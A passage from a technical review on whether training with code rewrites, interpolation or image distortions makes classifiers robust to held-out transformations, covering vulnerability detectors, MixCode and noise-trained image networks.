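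Another possible reason is that the pool contains a lot of nearly ordinary code. White space, new names and missing comments hardly affected the detectors, so a function with one of these rewrites is almost as good as an untouched one for training. A model trained only on functions with an extra void call never trains on ordinary code, and might do badly on any test function that lacks the call. Leaving out a whole family of rewrites at once, such as everything that inserts a comment, would help to separate these explanations, as would keeping the original functions in every training set. Risse and Böhme did not test composed rewrites or interpolation between functions.

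### Learning the rewrite instead of the flaw

Risse and Böhme conclude that the detectors overfit to "label-unrelated features", meaning features unrelated to whether the code is vulnerable. Overfitting usually means doing well on the training examples and badly on new ones. Here the test functions are new in every condition, and it is the detectors' ability to cope with a rewrite that fails to carry over.

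Suppose every training function contains an extra void function and a call to it. The model can do well by relying on whatever predicts the label when that call is present, and training does not penalise it for changing its answer when someone reorders the parameters. This resembles the linear example, where one copy fixed the sum of two weights but not their difference. The comparison is loose because the call appears in both vulnerable and safe functions, so it cannot predict the label by itself. The model must adapt to it in some subtler way, and Risse and Böhme leave the mechanism to future work.

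They have separate evidence that the detectors rely on the wrong features even without augmentation. For each vulnerable function in Devign, they retrieved the repaired version from the project's history. The resulting dataset, VulnPatchPairs, has 26,200 functions, half vulnerable and half patched. A patch reverses the correct label while leaving much of the text alone, which is the opposite of what a semantic-preserving transformation does.

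Detectors trained on the standard Devign data had an average accuracy of 0.657 on standard test functions but scored only 0.434 on the pairs. Training on the pairs raised accuracy on them to 0.598 but lowered accuracy on the standard test set to 0.559.

The 0.434 is odd because a detector that couldn't tell a function from its patched version would give both the same answer and score exactly 0.5. CodeBERT scored 0.294, which is possible only if it got both answers wrong in at least 41% of the pairs, labelling the patched version vulnerable and the unpatched one safe. Some feature of the patched code must have led it to predict a vulnerability, but Risse and Böhme do not identify that feature.

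Wrong labels lower the scores further. Risse and Böhme checked 100 randomly chosen functions labeled vulnerable in Devign and found that 68 were vulnerable and 23 were not. They could not decide on the other nine within ten minutes each. If 23% of the "vulnerable" functions in the pairs are harmless, even a perfect detector would score just under 0.9, which is still far above 0.434. Risse and Böhme expect the comparisons between augmented and unaugmented models to hold despite the label errors, because the errors are the same for all the models. This seems reasonable for the direction of the effects, but less so for differences as small as 0.007.

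### Missing clean scores

Risse and Böhme's main results show poor transfer between rewrites. They do not include the augmented models' accuracy on untouched code, so they do not show whether narrow training raised it.

The missing scores also make the mismatched losses harder to interpret. White space hardly changes a detector's answers, so testing on code with extra white space is nearly the same as testing on clean code. If a model trained on some other rewrite does badly on this test, it has probably lost clean accuracy, and it would be misleading to call that a failure of protection. The figure of 0.032 combines losses in clean accuracy with failures of protection.

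In an appendix, Risse and Böhme plot how far the augmented models fall from their own clean accuracy under a different rewrite, and describe the results as very similar to those for the unaugmented models. If the average fall is also 0.025, the augmented models must have started about 0.007 lower on clean code than the unaugmented models. "Very similar" is too vague to support an exact figure, but it suggests that clean accuracy went down slightly, if it changed at all.

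Another weakness is that Risse and Böhme scored each model on the test set after every epoch and kept the highest accuracy, which a developer without the test labels could not do. They seem to have picked the best epoch separately for each measure. On clean Devign code, UniXcoder has a recall of 0.787 and a false alarm rate of 0.142, which together imply an accuracy of at least 0.787, yet its accuracy is 0.693. The numbers must come from different epochs, so readers cannot combine them to work out what kind of mistakes the rewrites caused.

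Other work on code gives little reason to expect augmentation to reliably improve clean accuracy. *Learning Generalizable Multimodal Representations for Software Vulnerability Detection* (2026) reports that earlier studies found limited and inconsistent gains from augmenting with refactored code, which is restructured without changing what it does. Developers still use such rewrites, although often more sparingly than Risse and Böhme did. The training recipe for *VulnScout-C* (2026), a small detector for C code, applies renaming and substitutes equivalent expressions, such as `i = i + 1` for `i++`, with a probability of 0.2. This leaves most of the code unchanged, which should limit any loss of clean accuracy.

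A high clean score cannot replace a robustness test. *SoK* (2025) compared six large language models and a fine-tuned UniXcoder and found little correlation between clean accuracy and robustness.

### Newer detectors under rewriting

*A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (2025) lists performance losses from renaming, reordering and reformatting code as a known limitation of the field. Evaluations of newer detectors tend to rewrite only the test code, so they measure how fragile a detector is but not whether training on one kind of rewrite protects against another.

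The results depend heavily on the choice of rewrites. *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* (2025) applied four changes to conditions and loops in about 23,000 functions, producing 48,000 variants. Negating a condition lowered performance by 15.8% on average, while splitting a compound condition into separate branches lowered it by 1.3%. UniXcoder lost 0.1% on average across the rewrites, although it had lost the most accuracy of the six detectors in Risse and Böhme's Devign test. The proposed explanation is that UniXcoder's pre-training included a task that rewards similar representations for perturbed copies of the same code. But Risse and Böhme used the same pre-trained model and found it much more sensitive than the others to a simple inserted comment, so any invariance the pre-training produced did not extend to comments.

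Names can matter much more than Risse and Böhme's random renaming suggests. In *ConceptCoder*, Rahman, Tong and Le (2026) fine-tuned nine open models with up to 8 billion parameters, then replaced variable names in the test code and inserted library calls that never run. They used only names and calls that had appeared in the opposite class during training. A vulnerable function therefore received names that had appeared only in safe training code, which added misleading clues, whereas random renaming removes them. After ordinary fine-tuning, the models' average F1 was 66.3 out of 100 on clean code from one dataset and 55.1 on a broader one, but 18.3 on the rewritten code.

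Rahman, Tong and Le's remedy trains the model without augmentation, first to label individual statements with seven concepts, such as "null check" and "memory free", and then to judge whether the whole function is vulnerable. This raised average F1 to 72.2 and 58.5 on the two clean datasets and to 26.3 on the rewritten code. Every model improved on both clean and rewritten code, with no trade-off between the two, but most of the drop in F1 on rewritten code remained.

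Another option is to remove irrelevant code before classification. In *LLMxCPG*, Lekssays, Mouhcine and colleagues (2025) use one language model to help extract a short slice of each program, containing the statements most likely to be relevant to a vulnerability, and a second to classify the slice. Slices never contain comments, so deleting comments from the program cannot affect the result, and the model doesn't have to learn this invariance. Risse and Böhme similarly note that a developer could neutralise some of their rewrites before training, for example by giving all identifiers standard names.

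Lekssays and colleagues tested four of Risse and Böhme's rewrites and describe their system as robust, but the results are mixed. On FormAI, a set of AI-written programs, F1 was 0.81 on the original code and stayed between 0.80 and 0.82 under every rewrite. On PrimeVul, a set of real functions, inserting code that never runs lowered F1 from 0.62 to 0.49, while moving the code into a separate function raised it to 0.68. The PrimeVul test set has only 80 functions, so a few changed answers can shift F1 considerably.

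On SVEN, a set of real security fixes that the system had not trained on, renaming the parameters lowered F1 from 0.70 to 0.61. The original 0.70 is only slightly better than the 0.67 a detector would score by flagging every function, since half of the SVEN functions are vulnerable. Inserting unused code made the system flag fewer functions, both vulnerable and safe, which lowered F1 to 0.63 but raised accuracy from 0.60 to 0.62.

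Asking a model to explain its reasoning also seems to make its answers more stable but less accurate. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?*, fine-tuned five models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters, with and without written reasoning, and tested them under seven rewrites similar to Risse and Böhme's. Without reasoning, F1 fell by between 3.9 and 7.2 points. With reasoning, most losses were at most 1.1 points, but scores on the original code were much lower. One of the models, Qwen3-8B, scored 83.7 without reasoning and 67.4 with it at telling vulnerable functions from unrelated safe ones. Even after the largest loss in the study, the version without reasoning would still have scored above 76. The reasoning version's score drops less when code is rewritten, but it would find fewer of the vulnerabilities in that code.

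Huang and colleagues also repeated the patch comparison on these newer models. After training on vulnerable and unrelated safe functions, the models without reasoning raised false alarms on 22% to 30% of unrelated safe functions, but on 94% to 95% of patched ones. They hardly distinguished a vulnerable function from its repaired version. This is closer than CodeBERT's reversed answers to how a detector that ignores the flaw would behave. The models with reasoning raised false alarms on 40% to 65% of patched functions.

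Rewriting code also lowers the success rate of the most capable current systems. In *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis*, Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents that must search a whole codebase and produce an input that triggers the vulnerability. They collected 21 kinds of rewrite from programmers' edits in real projects, such as moving repeated statements into a shared helper function. Across six combinations of model and agent software, the average success rate fell from 32.8% on the original code to 20.4% on the rewritten version. Part of the gap may come from the choice of tasks, since Zhu and colleagues kept only those that one of the agents, GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex, had already solved in their original form.

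That agent succeeded 63.3% of the time on the original code. Renaming identifiers cut its success rate to 23.3%, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to confusing names. On reformatted code, the rate was 66.7%. Three of the natural rewrites lowered the rate to an average of 34.4% when applied separately and to 20.0% when applied together. A few rewrites helped other agents, and one raised Claude Sonnet 5's success rate from 16.7% to 26.7%. *A Systematic Study of Code Obfuscation Against LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (2025) also found that disguising code sometimes improved detection by removing misleading surface cues.

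Zhu and colleagues argue that training on varied data is not an effective defence, because the agents' models have presumably trained on huge numbers of real edits and still fail. Their experiment cannot settle this, since they did not train any model on the rewrites. They also did not compare the agents' models with one that had seen fewer edits, which might have done even worse.

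## Code classifiers trained on mixed rewrites

Risse and Böhme's leave-one-out test on vulnerability detectors gave some support to pooling rewrites, but they did not try interpolation. *MIXCODE* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2022) combined the two by refactoring programs and then averaging pairs of programs and their labels. This improved classifiers on both original and refactored code, but the models were tested on the same refactorings they had trained on.

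### Averaging two programs

MixCode has 18 refactorings. Some rename variables or methods, some insert dead code that never runs, such as an `if (1 == 0)` block, and some make small changes that keep the code equivalent, such as replacing `a = 1` with `a = 1 + 0`. The method takes five steps in each pass through the training data.

1. Apply one randomly chosen refactoring to each program and keep its label.
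2. Pair each refactored program with a random original program, which may have a different label.
3. Convert both programs to vectors.
4. Draw a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, and average the two vectors and the two labels.
5. Train the model on the averages.

For an original program $x_i$ and another program $x_j$, with $r$ the refactoring and $v$ the conversion to a vector, the mixup formula becomes

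$$\tilde{x} = \lambda\, v(x_i) + (1-\lambda)\, v(r(x_j)), \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda) y_j$$

Suppose program A belongs to class 0 and its vector begins (10, 40, 25), while program B belongs to class 1 and its vector, after refactoring, begins (20, 30, 5). With $\lambda = 0.2$, the mixture begins (18, 32, 9), and its label is 20% class 0 and 80% class 1.

Averaging makes less sense for code than for pictures. Some models receive a program as a list of token numbers. If 10 stands for `for` and 30 for `return`, an equal mixture gives 20, which may stand for something unrelated. MixCode limits the problem by drawing the mixing weight $\lambda$ from a Beta distribution that favours values near 0 and 1. With the distribution's parameter $\alpha$ at 0.1, the setting used for the main results, one program has at least 95% of the weight in about three quarters of the mixtures. When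 Dong and colleagues raised $\alpha$ to 0.5, which makes near-equal mixtures more common, the convolutional networks that read token sequences scored below 1%.

Most MixCode examples are therefore close to a real program, and about half consist mainly of an original program. The main baseline, "basic augmentation", used only refactored programs for training, so MixCode's advantage over it may come partly from keeping the original code.

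### The 2022 results

Dong and colleagues tested seven types of model on two tasks. The first was to identify which problem a program solves, out of 250 for Java (the Java250 dataset) or 800 for Python (Python800). The second was to detect bugs in Java code from real bug fixes (CodRep1) and in students' Python assignments (Refactory). The models ranged from a "bag-of-tokens" network, which uses only the frequencies of operators and keywords, to the pre-trained CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT.

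MixCode beat both basic augmentation and ordinary training in all 18 combinations of model and dataset, on original and on refactored code. Its largest accuracy gain over basic augmentation on original code was 6.24 points, for a graph network on Refactory. On refactored code, the largest gain was 26.06 points, for the bag-of-tokens network on Java250. The average gain on refactored code was 5.58 points, or 3.1 points without the two bag-of-tokens models.

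| Training (clean / refactored accuracy, %) | Java250, bag-of-tokens | Python800, bag-of-tokens | Java250, CodeBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 71.66 / 40.21 | 67.31 / 38.76 | 96.37 / 89.71 |
| Refactored code, no mixing | 76.63 / 52.11 | 67.46 / 39.04 | 96.46 / 92.19 |
| Originals mixed with originals | 73.09 / 43.87 | 68.27 / 40.46 | 96.54 / 91.17 |
| Originals mixed with refactored code | 82.32 / 78.17 | 67.88 / 63.65 | 96.98 / 93.17 |
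| Refactored code mixed with refactored code | 82.13 / 66.62 | 65.67 / 62.35 | 95.17 / 93.01 |

Dong and colleagues cite the Python800 bag-of-tokens model, with 68.27% on clean code and 63.65% on refactored code, as an example of how small the gap between the two accuracies had become. Those scores belong to different models. The model that scored 68.27% on clean code was trained on mixes of original programs only, and it scored 40.46% on refactored code. The model that scored 63.65% on refactored code scored 67.88% on clean code, so the gap is still small, at about four points.

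The models in the last row of the table used the same kind of data as basic augmentation and differed only in mixing it, which helps to isolate the effect of interpolation. Mixing refactored programs with each other beat basic augmentation in 13 of the 18 combinations on refactored code, but in only 8 on clean code. Interpolation alone did not reliably raise clean accuracy when all the training code was refactored.

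### Seen and held-out refactorings

The refactored test sets contain five or ten altered versions of each test program, made with the same 18 methods used to alter the training data. MixCode's main results therefore don't measure how models handle types of changes that were held out of training.

The models that mixed only originals give a fairer test because they never trained on a refactoring. All 18 did better than models trained without augmentation on both refactored code, by a median of 1.7 points, and clean code, by a median of 1.3. Interpolation seems to give some general protection, though usually much less than training on the test refactorings.

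Dong and colleagues also ran MixCode with one refactoring at a time, which leaves most of the test changes held out.

| Refactorings in training (clean / refactored accuracy, %) | Java250, bag-of-tokens | CodRep1, graph network |
|---|---|---|
| None, originals mixed | 73.09 / 43.87 | 64.37 / 42.40 |
| Adding an unused argument | 87.24 / 42.72 | 65.72 / 55.09 |
| Adding a dead `if` | 83.91 / 68.34 | 65.82 / 55.16 |
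| All 18 | 82.32 / 78.17 | 65.42 / 55.01 |

On Java250, training on code with an added unused argument gave the best clean accuracy of any method but almost no protection. A developer choosing by clean accuracy would have picked one of the most fragile models. On CodRep1, however, each refactoring used alone protected the model about as well as all 18 together, so narrow training generalized on that dataset.

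Pooling more refactorings didn't always help either. On Java250, training on the nine refactorings with the highest clean scores, none of which inserts dead code, gave 86.34% accuracy on clean code and 43.50% on refactored code. Training on the other nine gave 82.63% and 78.19%. As with the copies in the linear model, what the refactorings changed mattered more than how many there were. But on Python800, training on a pool without dead-code insertion gave 56.47% on refactored code, although none of its refactorings exceeded 42.14% alone.

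The bag-of-tokens results need some caution because the rise in clean accuracy from 73% to 87% is hard to explain. An unused argument hardly changes the frequencies of operators and keywords, so adding such copies to the training data should be nearly the same as adding duplicates of the originals.

Some of the refactorings also change behaviour. The example for renaming a library call changes `numpy.add` to `numpy.delete`. Dong and colleagues argue that the label still applies, which is plausible when the task is to recognise the problem a program solves. In bug detection, the same change can break a correct program but leave it labelled "correct".

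### Refactoring without interpolation

In the MixCode experiments, refactoring alone raised clean accuracy in all 18 combinations, but by a median of only 0.25 points. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2023) trained many of the same models again in *Boosting Source Code Learning with Text-Oriented Data Augmentation* and got less favourable results. For the bag-of-tokens network on Java250, random refactoring raised clean accuracy by 5.0 points in the 2022 experiments but lowered it by 2.3 points in the 2023 ones.

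The losses were larger when data were scarce. With 1% of the Java250 training set, or about two programs per class, random refactoring lowered CodeBERT's accuracy from 49.6% to 34.6%. Interpolating internal representations instead of refactoring raised accuracy from 49.6% to 55.3%.

*GenCode* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier study in which refactoring improved accuracy in 66.67% of cases and robustness in 41.67%. The GenCode method generates candidates with refactorings and text edits, then trains on those with the highest loss, which are the ones the current model handles worst. For pre-trained models such as CodeBERT, it beat MixCode by an average of 2.92% in accuracy and 4.90% in robustness. For newer code-writing language models, the average gains over no augmentation were below 1%.

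### Text edits and SenMixup

The 2023 study treated programs as text and tested seven methods from language processing. Random swap exchanges two statements and random deletion removes words from a statement, and either can break a program. SenMixup interpolates like MixCode but without refactoring, mixing the network's internal representations just before the final classifier.

SenMixup was the best method for clean accuracy in the simpler networks. It raised the convolutional network's score on Java250 from 86.61% to 95.35%, the largest gain in the study for models trained on the full datasets. Its effect on CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT ranged from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 1.2. Random swap did better on those two models and gave GraphCodeBERT its highest clean accuracy on four of six datasets.

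Dong and colleagues measured robustness with two attacks, MHM and ALERT, which rename local variables until the model makes a mistake. The attack success rate is the fraction of the model's correct test predictions that an attack makes wrong, so a model's accuracy under attack is its clean accuracy times one minus that rate.

| CodeBERT (%) | Java250, clean accuracy | Java250, ALERT success | Refactory, clean accuracy | Refactory, ALERT success |
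|---|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 96.39 | 53.46 | 96.22 | 42.51 |
| SenMixup | 96.56 | 51.19 | 96.99 | 41.13 |
| Random swap | 96.47 | 51.09 | 96.71 | 46.78 |
| Random deletion | 96.58 | 52.11 | 96.45 | 40.91 |
| Random refactoring | 96.42 | 52.23 | 95.94 | 48.78 |
| Method renaming only | 96.45 | 53.03 | 96.23 | 50.67 |

No method was consistently best on both measures. Random swap came closest, with the lowest attack success rate in five of twelve tests for each pre-trained model, but it made CodeBERT more vulnerable on Refactory. SenMixup rarely had the lowest rate, but it reduced the rate by 0.5 to 4.1 points in all 20 tests where it applied. Variable renaming was held out of SenMixup's training, so these reductions are further evidence that interpolation gives a little general protection. Dong and colleagues could not run these attacks on the simpler networks, where SenMixup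 had its large accuracy gains.

Their statistical tests also found no significant advantage in clean accuracy for the text methods over refactoring or no augmentation. The random mix of refactorings was significantly more robust than each of four single refactorings, although the single ones often had higher clean accuracy. The mix may have been more robust partly because, unlike those four, it included renaming local variables, which is what the attacks do.

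Text edits can also destroy the information a task depends on. In a task to identify a program's author, inserting synonyms at random lowered CodeBERT's accuracy from 90.98% to 59.89%. The edits obscured the author's choice of words, which is evidence of who wrote the program.

### Invariant pretraining

Mixing can also happen before the model learns a particular task. He, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Pretraining for Robust Code Representations*, continued the pre-training of four small models, including CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, on Java and Python functions and rewritten copies of them. Each copy had one of six changes:

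- random new variable names
- a while-loop turned into a for-loop
- a for-loop turned into a while-loop
- `x++` turned into `x += 1`
- `x += 1` turned into `x = x + 1`
- an if-condition reversed, with its branches swapped

The training has two goals. The model fills in hidden tokens, as in ordinary pre-training, and it also learns to give similar vectors to versions of the same function. For a function's vector $z_i$, let $P(i)$ be the other versions of that function in the batch. The second goal adds the penalty

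$$-\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p\in P(i)} \log \frac{\exp(z_i^\top z_p/\tau)}{\sum_{j\neq i}\exp(z_i^\top z_j/\tau)}$$

where $\tau = 0.1$ controls how sharply the penalty separates similar vectors from dissimilar ones. The penalty falls as versions of one function move closer together and other functions move away. It is a form of consistency regularisation.

He and colleagues then trained the models on two tasks, finding programs that solve the same problem ("clone detection") and classifying programs by problem. The transformed tests applied all six changes cumulatively, a combination the models had not seen, although they had seen every change in it. The additional pre-training excluded C and C++, so tests in those languages show whether the protection carried over to other languages.

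Training on mixed rewrites improved scores on transformed code in all 32 comparisons, by a median of 8.1 points for clone detection and 3.6 for classification. Scores on original code rose in 30 of the 32. CodeBERT's clone-detection score on Java250 rose from 77.28 to 82.44 on original code and from 51.16 to 59.27 on transformed code. On a C++ dataset, the transformed score rose from 25.59 to 31.43, so some protection carried over between languages. Most of the damage from the transformations remained, however, as the training recovered a median of only 29.6% of the lost score for clone detection and 8.7% for classification.

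He and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to the similarity penalty, but without it CodeBERT still got about 55% of the average gain on transformed code in clone detection. Its clean score on one dataset, POJ104, fell from the starting model's 85.47 to 83.87, whereas the full method raised it to 88.81. The penalty seems most important for keeping clean performance while adding robustness. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences may be noise.

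He and colleagues claim protection only against this family of changes. Hooda, Christodorescu and colleagues (2025) show in *Auto-SPT* why that restriction matters. The earlier studies they compare used only eight distinct rewrites in total. Hooda and colleagues had a language model invent new ones and searched for combinations that would fool a clone detector based on CodeBERT. On the detector's scale from 0 (equivalent) to 1 (different), the average distance between a program and its rewritten version was 0.243 with rewrites from earlier work and 0.947 with the new ones.

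### Learning to write equivalent programs

In *SEMREP*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) trained QwQ-32B, a language model with 32 billion parameters, to write its own equivalent versions of programs instead of using a fixed list of rewrites. They used reinforcement learning to reward versions that compiled and gave the same outputs as the original on a set of tests, and they rejected exact copies. They used half the training steps for this task and half for editing code according to instructions. They trained a comparison model only on editing.

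The robustness test altered comments, syntax and formatting in EditBench, a set of real editing tasks. During training, the model could write any equivalent program, including ones with new names or comments, so the test changes can't be cleanly divided into seen and held-out ones.

| Model (%) | Original tasks solved | Altered tasks solved | Outcomes unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 50.93 | 47.22 | 76.85 |
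| Trained on editing only | 53.70 | 50.93 | 75.00 |
| SemRep | 57.41 | 53.70 | 88.89 |

SemRep solved more tasks than the comparison model both before and after the changes. Its score fell slightly more, by 3.7 points against 2.8, a difference of about one task, but its results were more consistent. The comparison model passed some altered tasks that it had failed in their original form. These gains offset most of its new failures, so its overall score didn't reflect how often its results changed.

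## Image classifiers trained on one kind of distortion

Distortions of images are easier to compare than rewrites of code. A researcher can set the strength of noise or blur numerically, show the same pictures to people, and measure which parts of a picture each distortion changes. Researchers have therefore looked for rules that predict when training on one distortion will help with another. The best-known rule uses spatial frequency, roughly how fine the affected detail is. It explains some surprising side effects of training on noise, but it fails in several other cases.

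### Better than people, on one distortion

*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) compared image classifiers with human volunteers on twelve kinds of distortion. The volunteers saw each picture for a fifth of a second and then chose one of 16 categories, such as dog, car or knife. Over 82,880 trials, they did about as well as three well-known networks on small changes of colour and better on everything else, including noise, blur and rotation. Those networks had been trained on ordinary photographs, so Geirhos and colleagues next trained networks on the distortions themselves.

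They used ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, and trained each copy from scratch on pictures from the 16 categories. Each training picture got one type of distortion, usually at a random strength. There were three groups of networks:

- networks trained on a single distortion, for 100 epochs
- networks trained on uniform noise for half the pictures and one other distortion for the rest, for 200 epochs
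- networks trained on every distortion except one, for 200 epochs, leaving out either uniform noise or salt-and-pepper noise

Uniform noise adds a separate random amount to each pixel, with all amounts between two limits equally likely. Salt-and-pepper noise turns some randomly chosen pixels black or white and leaves the rest unchanged.

Networks in the first group far outperformed the volunteers on the distortion each network had trained on. The comparison favours the networks, because the volunteers had only about ten minutes of practice. Still, the result shows that ResNet-50 can learn each of these distortions, so a lack of capacity cannot explain its failures on distortions it was not trained on.

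Compared with training on ordinary colour pictures, training on one distortion slightly improved accuracy on a few others and reduced it on some. The most surprising results involved salt-and-pepper noise and uniform noise, which look much alike to people. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise scored close to 6.25% on uniform noise, the accuracy expected from guessing among 16 categories. A network trained on uniform noise did equally badly on salt-and-pepper noise.

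Training on more distortions hardly helped networks classify images with a distortion left out of training. The networks in the third group reached high accuracy on all eight kinds of image they were trained on, but only 11% to 14% on the noise left out. A network trained on that noise alone scored above 70% on it.

The networks trained on two distortions did better than those trained on one, both on the distortions in their training and on a few held-out ones, but they had also trained for twice as long. When Geirhos and colleagues trained a network on uniform noise alone for 200 epochs, it also did better than the one trained for 100, so much of the improvement may have come from the longer training.

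### High and low frequencies

A row of pixels that goes gradually from dark to light has a low spatial frequency, and one that alternates between dark and light at every pixel has the highest possible. Any picture is a sum of such wave patterns, with different spacings and directions, and the Fourier transform calculates how strong each pattern is. Broad areas of light and shade are mostly low-frequency, while sharp edges and fine textures such as fur depend on high frequencies.

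Blur weakens fast patterns, which change from one pixel to the next, more than slow ones, which change over several pixels. For example, we can blur two rows of four pixels, (0.6, 0.6, 0.4, 0.4) and (0.6, 0.4, 0.6, 0.4), by replacing each pixel with the average of itself and its right-hand neighbour, treating the first pixel as the neighbour of the last. The slow pattern in the first row softens to (0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5), which still has a light side and a dark side. The fast pattern in the second row disappears, leaving 0.5 throughout.

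Yin and colleagues classify a distortion by the change it makes. If $X$ is the original picture and $C(X)$ the distorted one, the change is $C(X) - X$, and the share of it at high frequencies is

$$\frac{\|H(C(X)-X)\|^2}{\|C(X)-X\|^2}$$

where $H$ is a filter that keeps only the high frequencies. Blur is a high-frequency distortion by this measure, because fine detail is what it removes. Gaussian noise, which adds a random amount from a bell curve to each pixel, affects all frequencies equally. Natural pictures have little strength at high frequencies, so Yin and colleagues count this noise as relatively high-frequency too. Fog adds a haze that varies gradually across the picture. Lowering the contrast moves every pixel towards the average, so the change has the same mix of frequencies as the picture itself, which is mostly low.

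Ford and colleagues found that training on Gaussian noise and adversarial training both made networks better at handling noise and many kinds of blur, but worse at handling fog and low contrast. To explain this, Yin and colleagues proposed that both methods teach a network to ignore high frequencies and rely more on low ones. That helps when a distortion damages fine detail, but makes the network more vulnerable when a distortion changes the broad pattern of the image.

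### Disturbing one frequency at a time

To test this, Yin and colleagues added a single wave pattern to each test picture:

$$\tilde{X} = X + r\,v\,U_{i,j}$$

Here $U_{i,j}$ is a pattern with one frequency and direction, scaled to a total size of 1. The number $v$ sets the strength of the disturbance, and $r$ is randomly 1 or −1, so the pattern is either added or subtracted. Repeating the test for every pattern at the same strength gives a map of the frequencies that cause mistakes.

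On CIFAR-10, the network with ordinary training made many mistakes at all but the lowest frequencies. Training on Gaussian noise or on adversarial perturbations greatly reduced the mistakes at high frequencies but slightly increased them at the lowest frequencies. The difference was larger when Yin and colleagues added random noise confined to a narrow band of the lowest frequencies, where the ordinary network made less than half as many mistakes as either of the other two.

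Placing a filter that removed high frequencies in front of the network also produced the same side effects, without any noise in training. The filter raised accuracy on Gaussian blur from 72.7% to 89.3%, but lowered it on fog from 90.0% to 81.9% and on low contrast from 82.3% to 69.2%. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs, a filter that removed low frequencies raised accuracy on fog from 57.2% to 64.6% and lowered it on Gaussian noise from 44.9% to 39.8%. These filter experiments are the best evidence for the explanation because they change only the frequencies a network can use.

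The full results for noise training show how large the losses can be. Each figure for a distortion is an average over five strengths.

| Accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, Gaussian noise | CIFAR-10, adversarial | ImageNet, ordinary | ImageNet, Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3 | 93.7 | 87.3 | 76.2 | 74.3 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 92.3 | 82.8 | 42.9 | 68.2 |
| Impulse noise | 54.3 | 83.1 | 68.8 | 42.1 | 67.9 |
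| Defocus blur | 84.6 | 83.7 | 83.6 | 50.2 | 52.9 |
| Glass blur | 56.8 | 80.5 | 80.2 | 41.9 | 52.2 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 57.2 | 47.4 |
| Low contrast | 82.3 | 57.0 | 77.0 | 44.5 | 35.8 |

Noise training lowered clean accuracy by 2.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.0 on ImageNet. Average accuracy over all 15 distortions in the CIFAR-10 test rose from 77.3% to 82.9%, but this is a misleading measure of robustness because the network lost 18 points on fog and 25 on low contrast.

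Noise training made the network look much more robust on the previous average but hardly improved another common summary, mean corruption error. This measure divides a network's errors on each distortion by the ordinary network's errors and averages the ratios as percentages, so the ordinary network scores 100. The noise-trained network still scored 98, because its errors on fog had nearly tripled from a low starting point.

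Researchers still treat these losses as a problem. *FastDINOv2* (2025), a method for training image models faster, adds Gaussian noise only to patches of a picture, to protect the model against high-frequency distortions while preserving its accuracy on undistorted images.

### When one noise protects against another

The networks that Geirhos and colleagues trained on either uniform or salt-and-pepper noise did not cope with the other kind. This conflicts with the frequency explanation, which predicts that training on one kind of noise should help with another. Both kinds change each pixel independently of its neighbours, so both spread over all frequencies, much as Gaussian noise does. A network that copes with one by ignoring fine detail should therefore cope with the other.

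But the prediction held in Yin and colleagues' experiments. Training on Gaussian noise raised accuracy on impulse (salt-and-pepper) noise by 29 points on CIFAR-10 and 26 on ImageNet. Hossain, Teng and colleagues (2018), in *Distortion Robust Image Classification Using Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, also found that training on one kind of noise protected against another. They fine-tuned VGG16, an older image network, on Gaussian noise, Gaussian blur or both. They report CIFAR-10 results for each combination of training and test distortion.

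| Trained on (accuracy, %) | Clean | Gaussian noise | Salt-and-pepper | Speckle noise | Gaussian blur | Motion blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 88.4 | 40.5 | 42.6 | 45.1 | 61.4 | 56.4 |
| Gaussian noise | 65.5 | 62.9 | 59.1 | 54.3 | 23.5 | 20.4 |
| Gaussian blur | 68.8 | 29.3 | 30.3 | 38.4 | 73.4 | 50.5 |
| Both | 83.4 | 59.1 | 51.9 | 55.1 | 69.4 | 53.0 |

Training on Gaussian noise raised accuracy on salt-and-pepper noise from 42.6% to 59.1%, though accuracy on clean images fell by 23 points. Training on one kind of noise can therefore improve accuracy on another, so the failure that Geirhos and colleagues found doesn't always occur. Frequency doesn't explain why the failure occurred in their experiment but not in the other two.

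Salt-and-pepper noise and uniform noise have similar frequencies, but their effects on pixel values suggest one reason a network might need different methods to handle them. Geirhos and colleagues turned pictures grey and reduced them to 30% contrast before adding either noise, which put every pixel between 0.35 and 0.65 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Salt-and-pepper noise then set some pixels to exactly 0 or 1. A network could learn to ignore those pixels and use the others, which the noise had not changed. That method doesn't work against uniform noise, because it alters every pixel.

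This doesn't explain the failure in the other direction. Averaging neighbouring pixels is an obvious way to cope with uniform noise, and it should help with salt-and-pepper noise too. A difference in contrast may be part of the answer. As Wiemann, Melchior and Saydjari (2026), in *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance*, show, salt-and-pepper noise that hits a share $p$ of the pixels changes a pixel of value $x$ by an average of

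$$p\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - x\right)$$

so it pulls the picture towards mid-grey. If it hits 35% of the pixels, a picture at 30% contrast fades to about 20% on average. The network trained on uniform noise had trained only on pictures at 30% contrast. Neither explanation has a direct test behind it, and Geirhos and colleagues left the cause open.

Their test was also harder. All their networks that hadn't been trained on the noise they were tested on scored close to chance, whereas Yin and colleagues' ordinary network already classified 54% of the impulse-noise pictures correctly. From that baseline, even a partial defence can produce a visible gain.

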